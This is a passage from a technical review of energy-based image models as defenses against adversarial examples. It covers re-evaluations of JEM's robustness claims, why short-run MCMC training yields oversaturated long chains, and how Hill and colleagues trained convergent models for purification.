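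Their main attack was PGD with 40 iterations and 20 random starts, and it took gradients through the sampling steps. Because sampling is random, they averaged the log-probabilities of each class over five chains. Using ten chains instead made almost no difference on JEM-1. For each image they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, under both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ norm, and plotted the share of images that kept their label at each perturbation size. The attacks took so much computation that they used only 300 images. They expected more than ten sampling steps to give more robustness but did not have the computing power to attack longer chains.

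In these tests JEM-0 was more robust than an ordinary classifier, and each increase in the number of steps improved robustness further. At many perturbation sizes JEM was less robust than the best adversarially trained networks, but it was reasonably robust in both norms, which adversarially trained networks tend not to be. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations above 12/255, Du and Mordatch's model was more robust than JEM.

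Grathwohl and colleagues knew that vanishing gradients could have produced these results, so they ran two attacks that use no gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves towards the original, and the pointwise attack is a brute-force search. Because PGD did better than both, they concluded that the attacker could use the gradients through the sampler and that the model was not "cheating".

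This check is weaker than it looks, because PGD can beat a gradient-free attack even when its gradients are only slightly informative. An attack with good gradients could still do much better than either.

### The re-tests

To create a standard test that works without tuning for each defense, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with very large steps, and whenever progress stalls, they halve the step and return to the best point so far. One version maximizes the usual classification loss, and the other maximizes a loss that does not change when the network's logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that does not use gradients.

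Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 and tested the same adversarial images on JEM-1 and JEM-10, so they did not account for the sampler in their attack. The JEM paper shows robust accuracies only as curves, and Croce and Hein estimated the reported accuracies below from its second version.

| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Sampling steps | Natural accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
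| 4/255 | 0 | 92.8% | 50.8% | 42.6% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 92.3% | 67.1% | 45.5% |
| 4/255 | 10 | 91.0% | 72.6% | 48.0% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 92.8% | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 92.3% | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| 8/255 | 10 | 91.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |

Energy training does give some robustness, since accuracy at 4/255 was 42.6% without any sampling. Most of what was lost in the re-test was the apparent benefit of sampling. At 8/255, ten sampling steps had appeared to add 28 points, but they added only 3.5 in the re-test. For comparison, when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which JEM-10 had appeared to match, its accuracy fell only from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

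Square Attack alone left JEM-10 with 79% accuracy at 8/255, although the model's true robust accuracy is at most 10%. A gradient-free attack can evidently fail on most images even when the model is weak, so the fact that PGD beat two such attacks in the original evaluation is little evidence for the robustness claim.

Hill and colleagues put JEM through the same re-test as Du and Mordatch's model, with PGD against the base classifier within 8/255:

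| Purification | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 9.3% |
| 10 steps | 90.9% | 12.6% |
| 1,500 steps (1,000 images) | 75.5% | 23.8% |

The first two rows agree well with the AutoAttack results. Plain PGD is a slightly weaker attack, so accuracy is about three points higher in each case, but the gain from ten steps is almost the same.

The third row tests Grathwohl and colleagues' expectation that more steps would help. Robust accuracy rose by far more than the statistical error of about 1.4 points, but natural accuracy fell by even more, and robust accuracy was still only about half of what adversarial training achieves under AutoAttack. The longer runs were also far from JEM's training conditions. With a 5% chance of a restart at every visit to the bank, a training chain lasted 400 steps on average, and only about one in fifty reached 1,500. Hill and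 colleagues suspect that non-convergent learning is the cause, because JEM's long chains produce oversaturated images.

A stronger attack might lower the 23.8% further. Hill and colleagues did not run BPDA with EOT on JEM or on Du and Mordatch's model. Sampling with JEM can take up to 30 times as long as with Hill and colleagues' network.

### Why it helped to ignore the sampler

PGD had already been less effective against Du and Mordatch's model when it took gradients through the sampling steps than when it ignored them, and the same seems to have happened with JEM. But the sampler doesn't account for the whole gap between JEM's reported and re-tested accuracies. JEM-0 does no sampling, and its accuracy at 8/255 still fell by 13 points in the re-test, so the original attack was too weak even without a sampler involved. JEM-10's accuracy fell by 38 points, which leaves roughly 25 points attributable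 to the sampler.

Hill and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives in the end-to-end gradient may have obfuscated it. The derivative of one JEM step is $I - \nabla^2 U$, so each step multiplies a small change by $1-c$ along a direction in which the energy has curvature $c$. If $c$ is 0.5 in one direction and $-0.5$ in another, ten steps multiply a change by $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ in the first and $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ in the second. Two directions that matter equally to the classifier then differ by a factor of 59,000 in the gradient, and PGD follows almost only the second. As in the two-well example, the gradient is correct only for tiny changes. A change of 8/255, multiplied by 58, would be nearly twice the range from black to full brightness, so the curvature must have changed long before that, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of an attack this size.

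For the cheap attack to work, its images also have to survive the ten steps, and JEM's own energy helps them to do so. The direction in which the sampler moves the image is

$$-\nabla U(x) = \sum_y p(y\,|\,x)\,\nabla f(x)[y],$$

an average of the directions that raise each logit, weighted by the class probabilities. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat has produced logits of 1 for cat, 9 for dog and 0 for truck. The probability of dog is then 99.95%, and the sampler moves the image almost entirely towards a higher dog logit. Instead of undoing the attack, the steps will usually reinforce it. This follows from using the same network as classifier and purifier, and a separately trained EBM without labels does not have the problem in this form.

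A little noise can restore the right label when an image has only just crossed the boundary between two classes. If a cat image has logits of 4.0 for cat and 4.1 for dog, for example, the sampler raises both at nearly the same rate, so noise can reverse their order. The FAB attack produces such images. At 8/255, JEM-0's accuracy was 66% under FAB and 7% under the stronger of the two PGD versions. Croce and Hein explain that FAB's images lie so close to the boundary that even a small random variation in the classifier is likely to undo the attack.

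The same effect probably explains why the two papers disagree about transfer. Grathwohl and colleagues had also tested adversarial images from JEM-0 on JEM-1 and JEM-10, at the suggestion of Croce and others, and reported that they did not transfer well. Croce and Hein found that theirs transferred almost completely. Grathwohl and colleagues had searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled JEM-0, which leaves each image just across the decision boundary, and they counted an image as unbreakable if sampling brought it back across. Croce and Hein's PGD attacks instead used the full 8/255 to maximize the loss.

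## The discovery that most trained models fail on long chains, 2019-2020

Both JEM and the model of Du and Mordatch produce garish images when their chains run far beyond the length used in training. Two papers from a group at UCLA showed in 2019 that this was the normal outcome of training an EBM on images, and explained why. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studied what a model learns from short chains alone. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* examined how to train a model whose long chains stay realistic.

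### A generator made of a hundred steps

Nijkamp and colleagues kept no image bank. For every weight update, they started new chains from uniform noise, ran them for a fixed number of steps, between 5 and 100, and treated the results as fair samples from the model. They wrote that they had learned "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", because even a hundred steps from noise come nowhere near the stationary distribution, and a model that learns from a wrong sampler will be wrong too.

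The images were still good. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, images generated with 100 steps from noise had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 23, while DCGAN, a well-known image generator of the time, scored 33. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

The reason lies in where training stops. Let $q_\theta$ be the distribution of images after $K$ steps from noise. The weights stop changing when

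$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta U(X;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[\nabla_\theta U(X;\theta)].$$

If the energy is a weighted sum of fixed image features, $\nabla_\theta U$ is the list of features, so the images at the ends of the chains have the same average features as the photographs. This condition does not involve the model's density $p$. Nijkamp and colleagues therefore kept the $K$-step chain as an image generator and discarded the density.

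The chain behaves like a generator. Blending two starting noise images gives a smooth transition between two faces, and a search over starting images can find one that leads to a given photograph. Both work only because the result still depends heavily on the starting image after 100 steps.

Short chains remain in use. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) trains with 100 steps and the same gradient weight and noise as the 2019 code and reports that training can be unstable on high-dimensional data. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) also runs a fixed number of steps from a fixed starting distribution and calls this an "efficient but biased sampler".

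### Where the density goes wrong

In a one-dimensional example that can be solved exactly, the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the energy is $U(x) = ax^2/2$. The model's density then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{a}$, so the correct value of $a$ is 100. The training chains start from uniform noise between $-1$ and $1$ and run for 100 steps with $\tau = 0.01$.

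At $a = 100$, a step removes only 0.5% of the distance to the centre, and the chains end with a standard deviation of 0.36. These samples are far too spread out, so training raises $a$ to about 377, where 100 steps are just enough to give the samples the spread of the data. But the density then has a standard deviation of 0.05, half of what it should be, and the samples shrink towards the centre if the chains run longer. With training chains of 25 steps, $a$ rises to about 1,380 and the density's standard deviation falls to 0.03.

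Nijkamp and colleagues saw the same thing in one- and two-dimensional tests. The short chains matched the true density closely. The learned energy had its low points in the right places, but its scale was much too large.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show how the network adjusts to the chain length in training:

| Training steps | FID | Average size of the image gradient | Steps × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
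| 5 | 213 | 7.78 | 39 |
| 10 | 183 | 3.85 | 39 |
| 25 | 92 | 1.76 | 44 |
| 50 | 68 | 0.97 | 49 |
| 75 | 65 | 0.65 | 49 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.49 | 49 |

The published code adds the full gradient at every step, so the last column is roughly how far the gradients can move an image. Colour values here run from $-1$ to $1$. If a photograph's values typically lie about 0.5 from mid-grey, a uniform noise image is about 42 away from the photograph. The network has evidently learned a slope that covers this distance in whatever number of steps it is given.

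The FID column overstates the benefit of longer training chains. To keep training stable, Nijkamp and colleagues added noise to the training photographs, with more noise for shorter chains: 0.15 at 5 steps, 0.1 at 10 and 0.03 at 100. When both used noise of 0.1, 10 steps gave an FID of 183 and 100 steps gave 133, so more than half of the improvement between the table's 10-step and 100-step rows comes from the cleaner photographs.

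### Expansion and contraction

To diagnose training, the *Anatomy* paper tracks two quantities. The first is the energy gap

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[U(X^+)] - \mathbb{E}_{s}[U(X^-)],$$

where $s$ is the distribution of images at the ends of the training chains. The second, $v$, is the average size of the image gradient $\nabla_x U$ along those chains.

When $d$ is negative, the photographs have lower energy than the samples. The weight update then widens the gap and makes the energy steeper, which is called expansion. When $d$ is positive, the samples have lower energy than the photographs, and the same update brings the two energies closer together and makes the energy flatter, which is called contraction.

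Stable training alternates between expansion and contraction updates. An expansion update steepens the slope, so the next chains reach lower energies, often below that of the photographs, and this causes a contraction. The contraction flattens the slope, so the following chains end at higher energies. In the training run that the paper plots, $d$ and $v$ rose and fell together, and a high value of either was usually followed by a low one within three or four updates.

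Training fails when one kind of update repeats for too long. Repeated expansion makes $v$ grow without limit, and the energies of photographs and samples move apart in opposite directions. JEM's divergences seem to be of this kind, since they began with a sample whose energy was far above the rest. Repeated contraction shrinks $v$ to zero, and the network gives every image the same energy.

A gap that swings around zero is therefore a good sign for stability and short-run image quality, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves on long chains. A perfect model would have $d = 0$, but a network can also reach $d \approx 0$ within a few updates from almost any starting distribution by adjusting its slope until the chains stop at the right energy.

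The behavior of long chains depends on how the gradient strength $v$ compares with the noise. Langevin sampling becomes gradient descent if the gradient is too strong and a random walk if it is too weak. In convergent learning, after an initial period, the training chains end in approximate samples from the model, and $v$ settles where the gradient and noise balance. In non-convergent learning, the length of the training chains determines where $v$ settles.

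### How long chains become oversaturated

The loss depends only on the energies of the photographs and of the images where training chains end. Short chains from noise stop while their energy is still falling, and the loss does not penalize this as long as the images look like photographs at that point. No training chain reaches the lower-energy images beyond it, so no update raises their energy, and a longer chain continues toward them. When Nijkamp and colleagues trained on CelebA with 100 steps and then sampled for more, the faces became oversaturated.

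Neither paper derives why these low-energy images look garish in particular. They probably look garish because lowering the energy from noise to photographs mostly strengthens colour and contrast, so further steps in the same direction overdo both.

Good evidence suggests that too much gradient relative to noise is enough to cause the problem. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues kept a convergent model's weights fixed and changed the noise in the sampler. The long-run images became oversaturated with less noise than in training and noisy with more. They were realistic only in a narrow range around the original value. A non-convergent model has the same imbalance because its weights produce a gradient that is too steep for the noise.

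The researchers applied the Metropolis correction to their long chains on a dataset of flower photographs, and the non-convergent model's images still became oversaturated, so finite step size can't explain the fault.

### Starting point and noise

Much depends on where the training chains start and how much noise they get:

| Chains start from | Little or no noise | Enough noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Good short-run images, oversaturated long chains | The same with few steps, but convergent with about 20,000 |
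| Photographs | Energy becomes constant | Convergent learning possible |
| Persistent image bank | Learns image features, then flattens | Convergent with 500 steps |

When training chains start from uniform noise, adding steps does not help if the noise added at each step is too low. With longer chains, the network learns an energy function with smaller gradients, as in the table for CIFAR-10, and the chains still move almost straight from noise to photograph without mixing.

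Chains that start at photographs fail for a different reason. With little noise they only go downhill, so the samples always have lower energy than the photographs and every update is a contraction. In the one-dimensional example, chains that start from the data and have no noise keep the right spread only if they don't move at all, which requires $a = 0$. Noise changes the answer completely. It spreads the samples out while the gradient pulls them back, and the two balance at $a \approx 100$, the correct value, even if the chain has a single step. (Real images are harder, because such chains explore only the neighbourhood of the photographs.)

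A model trained with a persistent bank and too little noise learns at first, then contracts once its chains can easily reach images with lower energy than the photographs. Du and Mordatch had avoided this by restarting 5% of their chains from noise. The *Anatomy* paper argues that such restarts prevent the collapse, and that nobody had recognized this role.

The right amount of noise is roughly the spread of the data in their narrowest direction. For 32-by-32 images with colour values from $-1$ to $1$, a step size of about 0.015 worked. In a two-dimensional test where the data had a spread of 0.15 in the narrowest direction, training with a step size of 0.125, a persistent bank and 500 steps closely recovered the true density. Training with a step size of 0.01 and 100 steps from noise produced the right samples, but the density was much too concentrated.

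### Steps, learning rate and optimizer

The main image experiments compared two complete recipes:

| | Non-convergent | Convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the chains | Uniform noise | Bank of 10,000 images, initially noise |
| Training steps per update | 100 | 500 |
| Step size | 1 | 0.015 |
| Noise in the sampler | None | Matched to the step size |
| Optimizer | Adam | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) |
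| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

The two recipes differ in every row, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters most. Readers have to rely on the paper's guidelines for each setting to judge that, and these are backed by less data. According to the guidelines, training needed none of the normalization layers, weight penalties and other stabilizers that earlier work had used.

The bank greatly reduces the sampling needed. Each weight update runs 500 more steps on 100 of the 10,000 images, so an image is selected once every 100 updates on average. After 4,000 updates, it has been through about 20,000 steps, the number that convergent learning needed when every chain started from noise. However, most of those steps used older versions of the energy, so they are a fair substitute for a long chain under the current weights only if the weights change slowly.

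This is probably why the learning rate matters so much. With SGD and otherwise suitable settings, only low rates gave convergent models. Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's update separately, sped up training and improved short-run images but seemed to prevent realistic long chains. Hill and colleagues also failed to get a convergent model with Adam throughout, so they switched to SGD partway through training.

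Adam itself may not be what makes long chains fail. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) used it in *EBM Life Cycle* to train models whose samples stayed realistic for 100,000 steps. They lowered the learning rate in stages from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, and the long chains failed without those reductions.

The number of steps is easier to interpret in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are older, simpler energy-based models with one layer of hidden units. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, found that these models learn the right distribution when the training chains are longer than the model's mixing time, and a wrong one otherwise. The mixing time grew during training, so a run can begin with long enough chains and lose convergence later, even if its settings stay the same.

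### Which models failed

The *Anatomy* paper shows oversaturated long-run images from three published networks: Du and Mordatch's ImageNet model; WINN, which learned by telling real images from its own samples; and a Wasserstein GAN's critic, which scores how real an image looks. The critic was never meant to define a density and is included for reference. The paper also claims that, to its authors' knowledge, every earlier convolutional EBM had the same fault.

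*EBM Life Cycle* extended the test to other kinds of generative model, with chains of 100,000 steps that started from CIFAR-10 photographs. The images became oversaturated with GLOW, a normalizing flow, and with a diffusion recovery likelihood model, which learns a series of energy functions for images with different amounts of noise. They became saturated much sooner with a score-based model, which learns the gradient of the log density directly.

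The recovery likelihood result contradicts an earlier claim that such a model's samples stay realistic over 100,000 steps. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues object that the earlier test ran 100 steps under each of 1,000 energy functions instead of all 100,000 under one. The objection seems right, but they tested a smaller version of the model because the code for the disputed version was not public.

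GLOW is the most informative case because its density has no unknown normalizing constant, so training can maximize the exact likelihood without Markov chains. Short training chains therefore can't have caused its oversaturation. Short chains explain how EBMs go wrong, but evidently a model can put its probability in the wrong place for other reasons too.

### Good samples and high likelihood

Images from short chains are evidence about $q_\theta$, the distribution after $K$ steps, which can match the data even when the model's distribution $p$ does not. Grathwohl and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limitation of JEM, writing that its samples come only from an approximation to the model.

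Likelihood looks like a better test, since it measures the density itself, but it has a blind spot. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on a perfect density of photographs, $p_{\text{good}}$, and 99% on garish images. For any photograph,

$$\log p(x) \ge \log\big(0.01\,p_{\text{good}}(x)\big) = \log p_{\text{good}}(x) - 4.6.$$

The loss is 0.0015 for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, which is too small to notice. Yet 99 of every 100 fair samples from this model are garish. *EBM Life Cycle* uses a general form of this argument to explain the energy landscape of non-convergent models, in which sampling chains escape from shallow wells around realistic images into much deeper wells elsewhere.

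Decelle and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch on handwritten digits. They trained three machines with 10 steps per update and then sampled from random starts. The machine whose training chains started from data reached a high likelihood but produced no digits in 100,000 steps. The machine whose training chains started from random states had a very poor likelihood but drew decent digits within 10 steps, though longer chains gave too many 1s. Only the machine trained with persistent chains both had a high likelihood and eventually drew proper digits, and it needed very long chains.

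The remaining test is to run long chains and inspect them. As *EBM Life Cycle* acknowledges, this can refute a model but not confirm one, because a chain that starts from a photograph may stay realistic only because it hasn't had time to escape. The same doubt applies to the convergent models in the *Anatomy* paper. The paper treats long chains from a bank as approximate samples from the model even when they can't move between wells, so it doesn't establish that each well has the right share of the probability.

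For purification, the contents of each well matter more than the shares. The researchers mapped the wells of their convergent flower model by grouping two low-energy images together if a chain started at one, with a slight pull towards the other, could reach it. Flowers in the same group looked similar, although the model was trained without labels. The paper shows this with example pictures but does not measure how well the groups match the flower species.

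## Training a model whose long chains stay realistic, 2020-2021

The method for training convergent models in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* used 500 Langevin steps per weight update. For their defense, Hill and colleagues got a convergent model of CIFAR-10 with 100 steps per update by training first with Adam and then with plain SGD.

Their energy network is small, with fewer than 700,000 weights, and they took its design from the earlier work on short-run sampling.

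### One weight update

Training begins with a persistent image bank full of uniform noise. The bank holds one image for each training photograph, which makes 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The algorithm then repeats the following steps 150,000 times:

1. Pick a random batch of photographs and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every colour value. This is about five levels out of 255.
2. Pick a batch of images from the bank and run 100 Langevin steps on each, using the current weights and $\tau = 0.01$.
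3. Put the resulting images back in the bank in place of the old ones.
4. Compute the usual EBM gradient, with the noisy photographs as the real images and the updated bank images as the model's samples.
5. Give this gradient to the optimizer, which updates the weights.

The algorithm has no Metropolis test and no penalty on large energies, and it never replaces a bank image with a fresh one.

The noise on the photographs limits how steep the energy has to become. Photographs hardly vary in some directions, and a density that matched them exactly would be extremely narrow there. If the density along one direction is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, each Langevin step multiplies the distance from the centre by $1-\tau^2/2\sigma^2$, ignoring the random noise added in the step. When $\sigma$ is below 0.005, this factor is below $-1$, so each step overshoots the centre by more than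 the last and the chain diverges. Noise of 0.02 on the data guarantees that $\sigma$ is at least 0.02 in every direction, which keeps the factor between 0.875 and 1.

### Two optimizers

Training uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the first 50,000 batches, then SGD with a learning rate of 0.00005 for the remaining 100,000.

The two learning rates aren't directly comparable because they multiply different quantities. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a weight can move by about 0.0001 per update even when its gradient is tiny. SGD multiplies the gradient itself by 0.00005, so its updates shrink as the bank images become more like the photographs and the two averages in the gradient start to cancel.

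According to Hill and colleagues, the model learns most of what makes its short-run images realistic during the Adam phase, but its long-run images are very unrealistic at the end of that phase. The SGD phase then changes the energy until long chains produce images similar to those from short chains. Hill and colleagues took the idea of switching optimizers from work on training classifiers, and switching let them keep Adam's advantage in short-run image quality.

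### How 100 steps can stand in for thousands

The printed algorithm leaves the batch size open. Assume 100, the size in the *Anatomy* recipe. Each update then continues 100 of the 50,000 bank images, so an image comes up once every 500 updates on average. Over the whole of training it comes up about 300 times and accumulates 30,000 Langevin steps, 10,000 of them in the Adam phase and 20,000 in the SGD phase. (The start is slow. After the first 500 updates, more than a third of the bank is still untouched noise.)

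Fifteen visits of 100 steps each are spread over about 7,500 weight updates, and each update changes the energy. If the weights were fixed, the visits would be exactly the same as one chain of 1,500 steps.

Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, describe what happens when the energy changes too fast for the bank to keep up. Let $q$ be the distribution of the photographs, $\pi$ the distribution of the images in the bank, and $p_\theta$ the model. With $q$ and $\pi$ held fixed, the weight update reduces

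$$D(q\,\|\,p_\theta) - D(\pi\,\|\,p_\theta),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero only when they are the same. The unknown normalizing constant appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves the difference in average energy that the algorithm uses. Maximum-likelihood training would reduce the first term alone. When the bank matches the model, the second term is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient vanishes and the update is correct. When the bank lags behind the model, the update also pushes the model away from the images in the bank. Crum and colleagues note that a higher learning rate makes this lag worse.

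The lag probably explains why the model's long chains still fail at the end of the Adam phase, even though a bank image can have taken 10,000 steps by then. The image took those steps under about a hundred different versions of the energy, and no version lasted long enough for the image to get where that version would eventually take it. Once SGD makes the weights change more slowly, bank images can drift to the garish low-energy images that a long chain would reach. Those images then appear in the second half of the gradient, and the updates raise their energy.

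Here a bank image advances by 0.2 steps per weight update on average. In the *Anatomy* recipe it advanced by five, because the chains were longer and the bank held only 10,000 images. The weights need to change more slowly to compensate for the slower advance, and the SGD learning rate is 0.00005, a tenth of its earlier value.

### Evidence that long chains stay realistic

As visual evidence, Hill and colleagues show short-run and long-run images from the model at six points between 10,000 and 150,000 batches. The short-run images change little after the switch at 50,000 batches, while the long-run images gradually come to resemble the short-run ones.

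They also measured the FID of long chains that started from training photographs. To calculate FID, one passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, a standard image classifier, and records the activations of a late layer. If the activations have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

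The comparison model used the same network and training, except that it was trained with Adam throughout. Over chains of up to 10,000 steps, the two-phase model's FID stayed fairly low, while the Adam-only model's FID rose quickly as its images became oversaturated.

The chains start from photographs, so their FID starts close to zero, and the curve measures how much the sampling damages the images. It is weak evidence of how well the model could generate images from scratch. The 10,000 steps add far too much noise for the good score to come from chains that barely moved.

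FID also compares whole collections of images rather than individual ones. If the chains turned half the cats into dogs and half the dogs into cats, the score would hardly change, but the defense would be useless. The curves therefore support the claim that long-run images stay realistic, but testing whether they keep their class requires running a classifier on them.

The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of optimizer either, because the Adam-only model's weight updates were never slowed down, while those of the Adam-trained models with stable long chains in *EBM Life Cycle* were. Slow weight changes late in training may be what keeps long chains stable, and SGD may be just one way to achieve them.

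### The computing budget

Hill and colleagues say they trained convergent models with 20% of the computing budget of the *Anatomy* paper. The number of Langevin steps per update fell by the same proportion, from 500 to 100, so the saving probably comes entirely from the shorter chains, with a similar number of updates.

The small network keeps the total sampling time modest for an EBM. In the reported timings, 1,500 steps on a batch of 100 images took about 13 seconds on an RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, the sampling for 150,000 updates would take about 36 hours on one card.

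### What goes wrong

A run that never leaves the Adam phase is easy to mistake for a success because its short-run images and energy gap can both look normal. Long chains are therefore worth running at several points during training.

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues report that images in a bank without rejuvenation often get stuck in one region of low energy and develop defects that last for many updates. A rough calculation suggests why the defects last. If the density is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a chain needs about $2\sigma^2/\tau^2$ steps to lose two-thirds of a displacement from the centre. For the finest patterns, where $\sigma$ is 0.02, this is only 8 steps. But if overall brightness varies by 0.1 from one photograph to the next, $\sigma$ across all 3,072 colour values is about 5.5, and the chain needs some 600,000 steps, twenty times as many as a bank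 image gets in the whole of training. A real model's density is not a bell curve, but an image that comes out too bright or too blue could plausibly stay that way.

The bank partly compensates for this because it mixes images from many past versions of the model. *EBM Life Cycle* gives the example of an update that tints its samples blue or makes them too bright. Samples from earlier updates don't share the defect, so on average the bank still has roughly the right variety.

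The usual remedy for bad bank images is rejuvenation from noise, as in JEM, but this can destabilize training. Fresh noise has much higher energy than a nearly finished image, so mixing the two in one batch makes the gradient erratic. Rejuvenation also limits how long chains last. The 2020 defense omitted it so that sampling would stay stable for any number of steps, and *EBM Life Cycle* describes the resulting models as stable for 100,000 steps or more.

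This choice is hard to sustain on larger and more varied datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. With one bank image for each of them and batches of 100, each bank image would be drawn only about 12 times in 150,000 updates and accumulate about 1,200 Langevin steps, fewer than the defense uses. A smaller bank would give each image more steps but could not cover the variety of the dataset. *EBM Life Cycle* reports that meaningful ImageNet models are very difficult to learn this way, so it rejuvenates the bank with realistic images from a generator.

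The network was another obstacle. In his doctoral dissertation, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense using Energy-Based Image Models*, Mitchell (2022) describes it as hand-crafted and very small. He writes that it worked very well on 32-by-32 images but would not scale to ImageNet at 128 by 128. He also calls the later training method "much more reliable", which suggests that the original one did not always work.

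### A retraining by another group

Crum and colleagues, who were not involved in the original work, trained five models on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and the same kind of schedule. They wanted to know whether better sampling during training would improve the defense, so they could judge how useful a future quantum computer might be for sampling.

| Setting | Hill and colleagues | Crum and colleagues |
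|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Switch from Adam to SGD | After 50,000 | After 125,000 |
| Learning rates | 0.0001, then 0.00005 | 0.0001, then 0.00005 |
| Langevin steps per update | 100 | 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 |

They used batches of 100 and found that training such models was hardly feasible without a persistent bank. After an attack on the classifier alone, 1,500 steps of purification with their models restored the right label for most images. The long chains must therefore have preserved much of the images' content, which is good evidence that the recipe works outside the group that devised it. The models trained with more steps per update gave better robustness.

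Their paper gives less evidence for switching optimizers. It says the switch has been found essential for stable, convergent training, but it cites the earlier paper on short-run sampling for this and reports no run without the switch. It also gives no FID curves or long-run samples, so its evidence for realism is indirect and covers chains of 1,500 steps, not 100,000.

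## Chain length: erasing the attack and keeping the class

Purification needs chains that preserve an image's class as well as its realism. A fully mixed chain would erase both the attack and the class, and the classifier would then be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. The defense can therefore work only if sampling erases the attack before it erases the class.

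### Why the class must outlast the attack

One might hope that a chain could lose both and then recover the class, since the model has learned what natural images look like. The data-processing inequality rules this out. Let $Y$ be the true class and $X_k$ the image after $k$ steps. Their mutual information $I(Y;X_k)$ measures how much one tells us about the other, and it is zero only when they are independent. A Langevin step uses nothing but the current image and fresh noise, so for anyone who already has $X_k$, the next image $X_{k+1}$ adds nothing about the class. There are two ways to split the information that both images carry together:

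$$I(Y;X_k,X_{k+1}) = I(Y;X_k) + \underbrace{I(Y;X_{k+1}\,|\,X_k)}_{=\,0} = I(Y;X_{k+1}) + \underbrace{I(Y;X_k\,|\,X_{k+1})}_{\ge\,0}.$$

It follows that $I(Y;X_{k+1}) \le I(Y;X_k)$, so further steps cannot restore lost class information. The same proof works with the attack in place of $Y$, so information about the attack cannot increase either. There is a useful range of chain lengths only if the attack information falls much sooner than the class information.

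Purification can still raise accuracy. After a PGD attack on the classifier alone, 1,500 steps of sampling raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Hill and colleagues' classifier from zero to 78.9%. A person could still see the class of the attacked images, but the classifier was failing to use that information. Purification helps when it mostly discards what misled the classifier.

The inequality does not say how fast information disappears. Liang, Mitra and Wibisono (2024), in *On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, prove a rate for energies with a single well. If the energy curves upwards in every direction at least as strongly as $x^2/2s^2$, and the steps are small enough, then

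$$I(X_0;X_k) \le \frac{\gamma^{2k}}{1-\gamma^{2k}}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_0)}{s^2}, \qquad \gamma = 1-\frac{\tau^2}{2s^2}.$$

The class affects the chain only through the starting image $X_0$, so the same bound applies to $I(Y;X_k)$. A model with a single well would therefore lose the class at an exponential rate too. The defense relies on energies with several wells separated by barriers to keep the class, and the theorem doesn't cover such energies.

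### How fast an attack fades

A toy calculation, with invented widths and not taken from any of the papers, shows how the fading depends on the shape of a well. Suppose the density along some direction is a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, so that each step multiplies a displacement by $\gamma$ and adds noise. With $\tau = 0.01$, as in the defense:

| Width $s$ | Steps | Displacement left | Spread due to noise | Full attack left ÷ spread |
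|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 13% | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 1,500 | Almost none | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 95% | 0.10 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 1,500 | 43% | 0.27 | 2.8 |
| No well | 100 | 100% | 0.10 | 17 |
| No well | 1,500 | 100% | 0.39 | 4.5 |

In the bottom row, noise alone moves a typical colour value by $0.01\times\sqrt{1500} = 0.39$, about twelve times the attack limit of 0.031. But the noise in each value is independent, while an attack changes thousands of values in a coordinated pattern. A full-size attack on every value has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, which is 4.5 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.39 along the attack's direction. A classifier that responds strongly to that direction could therefore still be affected by the attack, so the gradient also has to pull the image back.

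Removing about two-thirds of a displacement takes 50 steps in a well of width 0.05 and 1,800 in one of width 0.3. Doubling the step size $\tau$ would cut both to a quarter, so a chain length means little unless $\tau$ is also given.

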